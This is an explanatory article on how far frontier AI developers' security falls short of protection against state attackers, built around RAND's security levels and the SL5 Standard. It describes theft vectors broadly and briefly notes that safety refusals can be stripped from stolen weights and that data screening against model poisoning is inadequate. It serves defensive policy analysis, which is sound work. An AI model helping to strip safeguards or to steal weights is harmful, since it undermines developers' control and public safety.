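# Measuring the gap between frontier AI developers' security spending and what protection against state attackers requires

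## What is being compared, and in what units

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Their most valuable property is information, held in files, code, documents and the heads of employees. A foreign intelligence service can copy it without removing the original, so the owner may never notice. Security researchers and former US officials argue that defences good enough against criminals will not stop such a service. People measure how far the developers fall short in dollars, in staff, in years and on a five-point scale, often all at once.

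### What there is to steal

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are very expensive to produce, but once trained they are a file, terabytes in size for a large model, and whoever copies the file can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, supplies most of the vocabulary used here. It concentrates on weights because the costly inputs to a model, which are computing power, data and improvements in method, all go into them. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models by now.

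A thief who has the weights file also needs the model's architecture (its structure before training) and computing power to run it. A competent thief might work out the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). As an illustration, the money spent training GPT-4 once would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output from a stolen copy at that price.

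The thief also escapes the developer's control. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how customers use them. They can't monitor a stolen copy, and the thief can soon remove its refusals. In their talk *The AI Security Landscape*, Lahav and Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, say it is fairly straightforward to remove many safety measures once someone has access to the system.

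Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished training methods and design knowledge that let a developer build better models with the same computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND study, lists among them methods for cleaning data, training a model, improving it after its main training run and running it efficiently. The paper cites an estimate that the computing power a language model needs to reach a fixed performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. At that rate, a developer one year ahead in methods needs about a third as many chips to get the same result. Such a lead would be useful to a state that cannot buy enough advanced chips.

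Stolen weights can be used immediately but lose value as the model becomes outdated, whereas a stolen method can also improve later models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who had obtained it before publication would have had no model to run, but his side could have used it to improve every later model it trained. Doing so requires chips, data and engineers. A major state has these, but a criminal gang would have to sell the method on.

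Secrets are also harder to guard, because some of the most valuable ideas in the field are short enough for someone to learn by overhearing a phone call, whereas moving a few terabytes of data out of a building can trigger an alarm.

Few actual losses are publicly documented, and more of them involve secrets than weights. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* mentions a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system, which exposed details of system design, and a former Google employee charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. According to TIME's *Exclusive Report*, the consultancy Gladstone AI learned from talks with national security officials and data centre operators that attackers had taken intellectual property from a top US company's AI data centre. TIME does not identify the company or the intellectual property.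 RAND counts at least one leak, arguably two, of the weights of a model that was among the most capable of its day.

None of these cases documents a state copying a frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public.

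Weights and training methods are no longer the only targets. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. The agency and two other US offices saw no immediate and widespread threat, but an intelligence service would want such findings even if it had no interest in AI.

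### Attackers and security levels

How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attacks into five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, and protection into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each security level should stop the attacker class with the same number. RAND's team developed both scales with about thirty experts. The table follows the definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them.

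| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Who operates at this level | What the matching security level should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; skilled hackers making untargeted attacks | SL1: likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets | SL2: likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
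| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer means but real access | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely thwart crime syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people with skills in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | One year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: likely thwart most standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions |
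| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities | SL5: plausibly thwart most top-priority operations of those states |

The classes describe operations, so one intelligence service can appear in two rows. Its routine operations are OC4, and RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 of these a year. Its operations against targets that matter more than almost anything else are OC5. State-level protection means SL4 or SL5, but a developer at SL4 can still lose its weights to a state that wants them badly enough.

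The dollar figures in the table apply to the attacker, so stopping a $1 billion operation could take a defender more or less than $1 billion. The figures also don't measure what an attack costs the state that launches it. An intelligence service that has already paid for a way into common software can reuse it on other targets, and RAND warns that the marginal cost of such an attack is far below the full cost of developing it. Besides money, attackers at OC4 and OC5 have legal cover at home and the power to intercept communications, which no private group can buy.

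The numbers 1 to 5 rank the levels but don't measure the distance between them. The attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. The assurance of stopping attackers also weakens at higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its attackers.

OC3 covers both outside criminals and insiders, meaning people with legitimate access who commit theft or sabotage. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

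Any statement of a security level also has to name the asset it covers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set separate benchmarks for weights and for algorithmic secrets, and they consider it reasonable for a developer to pursue level 4 for its weights while holding its secrets at level 2, if it judges the weights to be the more likely target. "Company X is at SL3" is therefore incomplete, though the speaker usually means the weights.

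### Three gaps

With the scales in hand, "shortfall" can mean three different quantities:

- Level gap = SL needed − SL attained
- Resource gap = C(SL needed) − S
- Time gap = earliest attainable date − date needed

C is the yearly cost of maintaining a given security level, and S is the developer's current yearly spending on security.

The level gap counts steps on RAND's scale, so a developer that needs SL4 and has SL2 is two levels short. Because the levels are ranks, the number of missing levels means little unless one also knows which levels they are. Moving from SL1 to SL3 mostly requires known commercial practices, while moving from SL3 to SL5 requires isolated networks, specialised hardware and restrictions on what employees may do.

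The resource gap is measured in dollars per year, and its accuracy depends on how closely C and S cover the same items. If C includes the guards at a data centre and a cloud provider pays those guards, the developer's own budget will look too small by that amount. Buildings are a one-off expense, so an annual figure has to spread them over several years. Slower research is also a cost, perhaps the largest at the upper levels, and including it in C will change the figure greatly. Lahav and Nevo said in their talk that they had done only preliminary work on what SL3, SL4 or SL5 would cost.

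C may not exist for SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and called for developing new hardware to hold the weights of models in commercial use. If nobody can supply a level at any price, the resource gap is undefined, and it is more useful to ask when the level could exist.

The time gap is the delay between when a developer needs a security level and when it can reach it. Suppose a developer will need SL4 in January 2028 but cannot reach it before July 2029. The time gap is eighteen months, during which a model that needs SL4 protection would not have it. The gap would be negative if the developer could reach SL4 before needing it. More spending can shorten only some of the delay. For the top level of protection for secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list specialised construction, accreditation and possible coordination with government, which together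 can take years.

Public statements run these quantities together. A summary of a talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, puts most laboratories at level 2 to 3 against a needed level 5, then adds that level 5 could take five years of research and "massive investment". That is a level gap, something close to a time gap and a resource gap without a number, all in two sentences. (The estimate is also an old one.)

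Press coverage also moves between security levels and spending. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people, and that Reuters could not verify the claim. In Gupta's fuller account, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, the former White House official Brianna Rosen speaks of levels, while Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, wants the companies to invest more in cybersecurity. Both may be right, but a reader cannot infer Neuberger's conclusion from Rosen's statement without knowing what the missing levels cost and whether money is what holds the companies back.

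A developer can fall well short of the security level it needs without having a resource gap. Its budget may have doubled last year while its secure building is still under construction. Or the missing measure may require little money but make work much less convenient. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Revoking a few hundred permissions doesn't take a large budget, but it slows research. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* divides the work towards SL5 into hardware, software, personnel, facilities and support across all of them, and proposes it as a national programme, which suggests that much of it is beyond what one company could buy on its own.

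Staff numbers are another unit, and they are no easier to convert into security levels, because headcount doesn't measure experience. RAND's benchmark for SL3 calls for a security team with concrete experience of the persistent, well-resourced attackers that states typically employ, and its benchmark for SL4 calls for more of that experience.

### Two firms with the same budget

Alder and Birch are two invented developers, and all the figures here are illustrative. Each spends $200 million a year on security. Each needs SL4 for its weights by January 2028, and SL4 costs a firm of their size $300 million a year.

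Alder spends nearly all of its security budget on software and networks. It patches fast, monitors its systems around the clock and hires elite outside testers. But several hundred of its researchers can read the full weights directly, and it has no programme against insider threats. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes such a programme, as well as access for authorised users only through an interface that makes the weights harder to copy, so Alder is at SL2.

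Birch buys simpler tools. It keeps its weights in one controlled store behind a restrictive interface, vets and monitors the few people who can change that interface, and tolerates researchers' complaints about the delay. It meets the rest of the benchmark only adequately and reaches SL3.

Both firms have a resource gap of $100 million a year. Alder's level gap is two levels and Birch's is one. Alder first has to change how its researchers work, so it may take longer to reach SL4. If Birch can reach SL4 by January 2029 and Alder by January 2030, Birch's time gap is one year and Alder's is two years.

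If Alder received the missing $100 million and spent it on more of the security measures it already has, its resource gap would fall to zero, but it would remain at SL2. RAND makes the general point that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for a weakness against another. Any of those several hundred researchers could still copy the weights for someone who bribed them.

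## How the requirements for state-level protection are derived

The hypothetical firm Alder falls short of SL3 partly because it has no insider-threat programme. Every estimate of a shortfall, whether in levels or dollars, depends on lists of the measures each level requires. RAND compiled its lists in 2024 from interviews, a catalogue of attacks and a scoring exercise. A group of security engineers has since begun to turn the requirements for the top level into specifications that a builder or chip designer could use.

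### From interviews to benchmarks

RAND interviewed 32 experts (the study's conclusion gives 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier developers, eight of them in information security. Six were national security officials who specialise in information security, six were security experts from industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two were specialists in insider threats. The largest group came from the companies that people now grade on RAND's scale. This was hard to avoid, since few outsiders know how a developer handles its weights day to day.

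After defining the five attacker classes, the team listed ways to steal weights, which it calls attack vectors. The team included a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system. It also included vectors that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few that several experts said had been used in real cases that never became public.

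RAND identified 38 attack vectors in nine categories: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing that system, attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks, physical intrusion, compromised suppliers, and human intelligence. The vectors include exploiting software that the victim forgot to update and a military takeover of the data centre. As an example of a takeover, RAND cites the soldiers who broke into data centres across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup.

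The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each attacker class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), giving 190 scores. Each score represents the rough likelihood that a single operation by the most capable actor in the class would succeed against an average technology company at SL1. If a vector involved defeating a particular defence, such as a tamper-resistant chip, the experts were to assume that the company had it. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take further attacks.

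Each score covers a single operation, so a low score can still mean a serious risk if the attacker tries repeatedly. For example, an attack that works 5 per cent of the time has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts.

RAND collected initial estimates, showed the experts tentative scores, asked for corrections and then held workshops where the experts could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. It disregarded claims that contradicted known cases, such as the claim that an attack was impossible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

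RAND assigned each measure against a vector to the lowest security level whose attacker class scores above 1 for that vector. If the scores from OC1 to OC5 were 1, 1, 1, 3 and 4, the measure would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but likely feasible for OC4 or OC5. RAND suggests that many companies may not be considering these eight.

The rule determines where a defence first appears but not how strong it must be, because scores of 2 and 5 have the same effect. RAND decided the rest through further rounds of consultation, which considered how measures interact and the need for defence in depth (several layers of protection in case one fails). RAND acknowledges that the benchmarks rely on this extra judgement and do not follow directly from the scores. Another team could therefore derive different benchmarks from the same 190 scores.

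### A software flaw and a bribe

A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about, so no fix exists. RAND treats finding or buying individual zero-days as one vector and having access to them at scale as another. A single zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so a criminal gang can afford the cheaper ones. RAND expects capable states to have access at scale. It cites a Chinese law under which the state learns of zero-days before the vendor does. The experts disagreed a good deal about how feasible this vector is.

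RAND treats attacks using a few zero-days and attacks using many as separate vectors because they call for different defences. Monitoring software and a modest number of security layers can stop an attacker with two zero-days, who may run out of them before reaching the weights. An attacker with fifty can break one layer after another, and the monitoring software as well. The SL3 benchmark therefore includes two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. From SL4 upwards, RAND also stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. In its SL4 benchmark, hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store and protects the monitoring logs, so an attacker needs more than control of the software to defeat either protection.

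The human-intelligence category includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. The experts gave widely varying estimates for this category but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. RAND excludes insiders from its SL2 threat model, although it counts them among the biggest risks to a firm at that level.

The main countermeasures begin at SL3. The developer gives fewer people authorised access, requires more than one person to approve sensitive operations, and makes everyone else work through a restrictive interface like Birch's. It also runs an insider-threat programme and pays outside testers to act as disloyal employees. SL4 adds a more advanced insider-threat programme and occasional tests of employees' integrity. At SL5 the developer supervises everyone who enters the site and provides personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material,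 since a foreign intelligence service may threaten them instead of paying them.

Most of these measures reduce what a bribed employee can deliver but do little to stop him from taking the bribe. At SL3, a bribed researcher can still query the model but can't easily steal it.

### What SL4 and SL5 add

The table gives the main additions to RAND's benchmarks for weights. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it.

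| Area | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Central weight storage on dedicated devices; access through a restrictive software interface | Isolated weight storage; hardware limits on output rate; fewer means of communication | Completely isolated network, except for models in production use |
| Hardware | Security-minded purchasing | Confidential computing where available; code audits of device hardware; special hardware for external interfaces | Mathematical verification of key components; advanced defences against leaking signals |
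| Physical sites | Guards or locks at all times; sweeps for intruders and unauthorised devices | More guards; a log of all access; no devices near the weight store | Supervision for everyone; rigorous device inspections; protection equivalent to that for top-secret compartmented information |
| Staff access | Few people with access; approval by several people; insider-threat programme | Advanced insider-threat programme; integrity tests; vetting of investors and others with influence | Personal protection for key people; no way to recover a lost key |
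| Supply chain | Software inventory; suppliers as secure as the developer | Only pre-approved applications; a published integrity standard for all software | Software and hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside protected hardware. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the strategic next step for protecting weights, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

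Even a completely isolated network can leak. One expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year on classified US networks tested for leaks. RAND also cites a report by the security firm ESET on 17 families of malware, found over fifteen years, that used USB devices to reach isolated networks. ESET suspected that states were behind all of them. Isolation makes theft slower and more expensive, but a developer at SL5 still needs the other layers of security.

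RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience far more than SL3. The experts argued most about the measures that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture.

### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) supplies some of the detail that an architect needs and that an entry such as "extreme isolation of weight storage" lacks. The standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 with a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to do so. Its first draft therefore covers only what needs years of preparation, mainly buildings, chips and a vetted workforce.

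The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The catalogue describes each control in general terms and leaves blanks for the user to fill in, such as how often to run a test. Thiergart and colleagues keep the wording of 43 controls in ten families, fill in some of the blanks and add guidance for AI. Eleven of these controls cover the protection of systems and communications, nine the supply chain, five acquisition and five system integrity. The other thirteen cover access, staff, buildings, device identity, software configuration and the insider-threat programme.

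Ten of the 43 mainly refer the developer to NIST's existing supply chain guidance. Meeting all 43 would not be enough to reach SL5, because Thiergart and colleagues also expect the developer to meet most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

The design has an outer zone, the SL5 Network, with no connection to external networks. The inner zone consists of Weight Enclaves, each in a single facility, where only tested and digitally signed code may run with direct access to the weights. The design is meant mainly for a developer whose models are close to doing all its AI research. Such a model is most valuable inside the company, so it can be cut off from the internet and keep most of its value. RAND had assumed that customers would need to reach the models online, and the new design offers little to a developer that wants SL5 for a model of that kind.

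NIST's "Prevent Exfiltration" control, for example, requires organisations to stop information from leaving and to test whether they can. In the overlay, Thiergart and colleagues add a hardware cap on the rate at which data can flow out of a Weight Enclave. The time needed to leak the weights is T = M / B, where M is their size and B is the cap.

For example, if the weights are 2 terabytes and the cap must make copying them take five years, or about 158 million seconds, then B is 2 × 10¹² / 1.58 × 10⁸, or roughly 12,700 bytes per second. At four bytes of text per token, the whole enclave can send out about 3,000 tokens a second. If it runs 3,000 automated researchers, each gets about one token a second. A cap ten times higher would give each about ten, but a thief could then copy the weights in six months.

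To stay within a cap on output, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only results. They acknowledge that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output the developer needs, and they do not specify the limits. RAND's experts had already heatedly debated such caps. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work.

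Another control, "Dual Authorization", targets insiders by requiring two authorised people to approve certain actions. The overlay emphasises operations on the protected weights and their encryption keys. For operations on the weights, at least one approver must be from the highest of five staff sensitivity levels. The developer can enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic secret so that neither person can act alone. Thiergart and colleagues consider this particularly important because there are limits to how thoroughly a private company can vet its staff. Someone offering bribes has to find two employees willing to work together, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

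The acquisition control best explains the recommendation to start years ahead. NIST tells organisations to write security requirements into their purchase contracts. For AI chips, the overlay lists an identity built into the hardware, memory that the host computer cannot read, encrypted links between chips, and protection against tampering. Current products fall short of this list. For instance, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host's processor, and commercial suppliers leave physical attacks out of their threat models. Engineers have to design these features into a chip before it is manufactured, so a developer that asks for them once the chip is on sale has to wait for a later generation.

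The same control requires shielded enclosures for the racks that process protected models. Computers give off electromagnetic signals, and RAND cites researchers who used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside the room. The enclosures must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, reducing their power by a factor of ten billion. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, current data centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against such leaks outside classified sites. Thiergart and colleagues list the full 100 decibels among their open questions, so this expensive requirement may be reduced.

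Official standards are at an earlier stage. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a NIST draft that analyses threats and security gaps in AI data centres and proposes basic recommendations. NIST (2026) also scheduled workshop talks on the SL5 overlay and a "RAND SL3 Standard", which suggests interest, but the overlay is still a private group's draft.

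### Knowledge in people's heads

A cap on outgoing data doesn't protect a short idea from theft. At 12,700 bytes per second, a page of notes would leave the enclave in about a quarter of a second, and an employee who remembers the page could leak it without using the network.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the 2024 framework to algorithmic secrets and found 44 attack vectors. They call their benchmarks for secrets insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). Their participants rated human intelligence and other risks outside computing as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Someone with a budget of $1,000 can try to learn secrets by buying a researcher a drink or listening to an incautious conference talk.

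Under RAND's 2024 rule, level 1 would include some defence against any attack vector that every class of attacker can use. Insider-threat programmes nevertheless start only at ISL3. This is probably also because of the burden they place on the firm, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe ISL1 and ISL2 as ordinary good practice with minimal effect on operations.

Their central measure is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person, team and computer system only the knowledge it needs. A developer protects weights by keeping them in a few guarded places. It can't do that with what its employees know, so it tries to ensure that few of them know everything. If one team cleans the training data and another chooses the settings for the training run, a spy in the first team can't report the settings. But his honest colleagues can't see them either, and may waste months on a method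 that the second team knew would fail.

ISL3 supplements the insider-threat programme with formal classification of information, divided networks and checks on suppliers. ISL4 and ISL5 include shielded and compartmented buildings, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more here than in protecting weights, because the restrictions extend to everyday conversation. The developer also has to protect its weights to a suitable level, since stolen weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

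The study estimates what a firm would probably need if it wanted to keep a given secret from a given class of attacker. It does not recommend a level of protection. Whether the secret is worth the disruption that protection would cause is for the firm or its government to decide.

### How far the levels can be tested

Nobody has shown that any system meets SL5. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was impossible to meet, and Thiergart and colleagues present it as a goal for the end of the decade. Hired attackers can prove that a defence fails, but no test reproduces an operation on the scale of OC5. Even if a developer completed a facility designed to meet SL5, the claim that it does so would therefore rest largely on argument, which explains the cautious "plausibly" in RAND's definition.

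RAND's scores describe attacks on a company at SL1. The experts did not score the same attacks against a company that had adopted the SL4 benchmark, so the claim that this benchmark would stop OC4 rests on their general judgement. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever present a significant hurdle to OC5. If the first group is right, much of what SL4 and SL5 add is unnecessary, and if the second is right, no list of measures would be enough against OC5.

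The experts also agreed more about which measures belong in each benchmark than about which ones contribute most to security. This makes it hard to reduce a benchmark to a cheaper set of essential measures.

RAND's benchmark for the top level, SL5, requires protection equivalent to that for top-secret compartmented information. There is some historical evidence about this level, as RAND names US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. This evidence is biased, however, because the public hears of some successful thefts and almost never of failed attempts.

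The SL5 Standard gives RAND's levels little independent support, because Thiergart and colleagues adopt RAND's description of the attacker and some of the same people advised both projects. Both teams thank Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud, and Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND study, is chief executive of the security company Irregular, according to its *Securing AI Model Weights*, and Thiergart and colleagues also thank its chief technology officer. Such overlap is natural in a small field, and both teams note that the people they consulted do not necessarily endorse the results.

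RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expects to correct them. It warns that its assessments may understate the threat, since attackers probably have methods that the experts don't know about. It also assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A developer would find it much harder to defend itself against its own government if that government were willing to use state power against it.

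Thiergart and colleagues also say they don't know whether private vetting can be good enough, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state. At least one of the 43 controls does not yet work against the state attackers it is meant to stop. It requires developers to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries.

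The feasibility scores describe mid-2024, and Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, has since warned that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. If AI tools raised OC3's score from 1 to 2 on one of the eight vectors that only states could use, RAND's rule would move the countermeasure for that vector from SL4 down to SL3. A developer that had just reached SL3 without that countermeasure would then be back at SL2.

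## Which level of protection is needed, and by when

RAND's benchmarks describe what SL4 and SL5 involve, but RAND notes that the levels do not imply what outcome a developer should aim for. Deciding whether a developer needs either level requires judging which attackers will attempt a theft, how much harm it would do, how long the stolen material would stay valuable, and how much research delay is worth accepting to prevent it.

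The level gap depends on which attackers someone thinks the companies need protection against, so people who agree on every fact about the companies' defences can still disagree about the gap. An unverified claim in Daily Sabah puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. If they are at SL3, the gap is zero for someone who worries mainly about criminals and insiders, one level for someone who expects routine state operations, and two levels for someone who expects a state to make these companies a top priority.

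In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, said that the protection a company needs depends on the attacker's priorities. He said SL4 might be enough for a company that was number 400 on China's list of targets. He thought the leading AI companies needed SL5 because the most capable states would realistically put them near the top. Inspecting the companies' systems can't confirm this forecast of how foreign governments would rank them.

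### Whether to aim for the top

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for full protection in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, around 2027. He also expected every intelligence service to make AI its first priority once governments understood this. He feared that a state would steal a model able to do AI research by itself, just before the developer set it to work on its successors. Even a state that had been far behind could then automate its own research immediately. By contrast, he didn't think that stealing GPT-4's weights would help China much.

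Aschenbrenner wanted the same protection for algorithmic secrets years earlier, because developers were already inventing the methods that such a model would use. He thought keeping them secret could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in 2026, but the prediction is hard to check because a successful theft might well stay secret.

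*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) compares the leading developers to private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories. For the riskiest models, Arnold wants government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff, and a classification system that treats models and the methods behind them as state secrets. Part of his evidence is a Gladstone AI report describing attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. This is a good argument for better physical security, but it concerns sabotage, and a developer vulnerable to sabotage could still be well protected against theft.

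Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* gives the fullest account of the opposing view, though Brundage rejects it. The essay uses "security doomer", half in jest, for anyone who thinks that developers can't protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. The argument for this view is that an attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once, and that states will spend heavily on an attack. Stuxnet, which sabotaged an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost about a billion dollars.

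The doomers also argue that restricting access slows research, because if fewer employees can see a model or a method, fewer can improve it. At the extreme, this would eliminate the lead that the restrictions were meant to protect. Brundage thinks a company could not accept a measure that halved its speed or drove its researchers to a competitor. Nor could it require a security clearance from everyone, since many of its essential staff are not US citizens.

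Brundage accepts much of this but narrows the task to protecting the weights of some models, some of the time, as cheaply as possible. Weights are large, and almost nobody who uses a model, including most researchers, needs direct access to them. He compares them to the private keys of the authorities that vouch for websites' identities. Those keys would be worth billions to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while much of the world relies on them. The comparison is encouraging, but it makes protecting weights look easier than it is, because such a key is tiny and performs one simple operation, whereas a model runs on many chips and answers open-ended questions.

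He would not try to protect most algorithmic secrets, because they are too easy to pass on. Aschenbrenner disagrees. He thinks only dozens of people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough, and he points out that quantitative trading firms keep secrets that someone could give away in an hour's conversation. But those firms mostly face competitors. Their record suggests that a developer could resist industrial spies, but it is much weaker evidence that one could resist a foreign service prepared to threaten employees' families.

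Aschenbrenner replies to the concern about speed that a 10 per cent slowdown may hurt one company acting alone, but that the United States would be better off if every company accepted it. He argues that it is better to keep an advantage that grows 10 per cent more slowly than to have all of it stolen.

Whether he is right depends on how much security slows research. Suppose American developers make 12 months' worth of progress a year, and a rival state would make 8 on its own. If the rival steals everything, it keeps pace and the American lead never grows. If security stops all theft and slows research by 10 per cent, the Americans make 10.8 months of progress and their lead grows by 2.8 months a year. If it slows research by 50 per cent, they make 6 months of progress and lose 2 months of their lead each year. The break-even point is a slowdown of one third, or less if some theft continues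 despite the security.

### Protection that rises with capability

Developers mostly match the level of protection to what a model can do. Their published policies, called safety frameworks, require stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. Arnold proposes a similar approach in law, which would leave low-risk models unregulated and require military-grade security only for models that cross thresholds in abilities such as autonomous decision-making and strategic planning.

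This approach sensibly limits the burden of security. RAND also restricts its advice to models whose weights are critical to secure, and notes that there is no point in guarding copies of a model its developer has already published. Applying SL5 to every model would slow down a great deal of harmless work.

This approach lets whoever sets the thresholds define what protection is needed. The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, lets each developer designate the capabilities that make a model require SL5. A developer could therefore remove its level gap by raising a threshold, without changing its security.

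Timing is a harder problem, because a developer finds out what a model can do by testing it, usually when training is finished or well advanced. If the tests show that the model needs a shielded building and a new kind of chip, the developer should have started on them years earlier. A threshold can trigger measures that take weeks, such as withdrawing access permissions, but for slower ones the developer has to act on a forecast of what its future models will be able to do.

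### If rivals catch up anyway

Another objection to high security is that stolen models soon lose their value. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best models. If so, someone who steals a model on the day of its release gets it about four months before a free equivalent appears, which looks like a poor return on a billion-dollar operation.

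*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published by RAND, generalizes this argument. In its economic framework, an actor acquires a capability if its value exceeds the cost of acquiring it. Once someone has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware improves, methods become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More and more actors then find it worth acquiring, even if policy stays the same.

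Sytsma concludes that measures which make an AI capability more expensive to acquire, such as export controls, give governments limited time, which they should use to build defences and to control the other things someone needs to turn the capability into harm. He does not treat failure as inevitable, because a control regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them.

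Protection against theft also raises the cost of acquisition, so the framework fits it fairly well. Brundage wants stealing weights to cost much more than recreating them. By that test, a model needs less protection as it ages. For example, suppose reproducing a new model costs $1 billion and the cost falls by two-thirds each year, roughly the pace of the efficiency gains described earlier. After about 4.2 years, it reaches $10 million, the budget of an OC4 operation. A state might then as well build the model as steal it. If somebody publishes an equally good open-weight model, the cost of acquisition immediately drops to almost nothing.

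Theft could still do harm. The four-month estimate compares publicly available models, but the most valuable models may be ones that nobody outside the company has seen. The Cipher Brief argues that stolen internal models, designed to automate research or produce training data, could help Chinese developers create their next generation. If a developer uses such a model privately for six months before releasing it, and an open-weight equivalent follows four months after the release, someone who stole the model at the start has a ten-month lead over those who wait for the equivalent. If the model also doubles the speed of the thief's research, the thief completes twenty months of work in that time.

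The four-month lag may be partly the result of leaks. Aschenbrenner thinks poor protection of secrets is the most likely way for China to stay competitive. To the extent that rivals catch up by stealing methods, better security would lengthen the lag. Nobody has published a breakdown of how much rivals catch up through independent work, copied outputs and theft, so the size of this effect is unknown.

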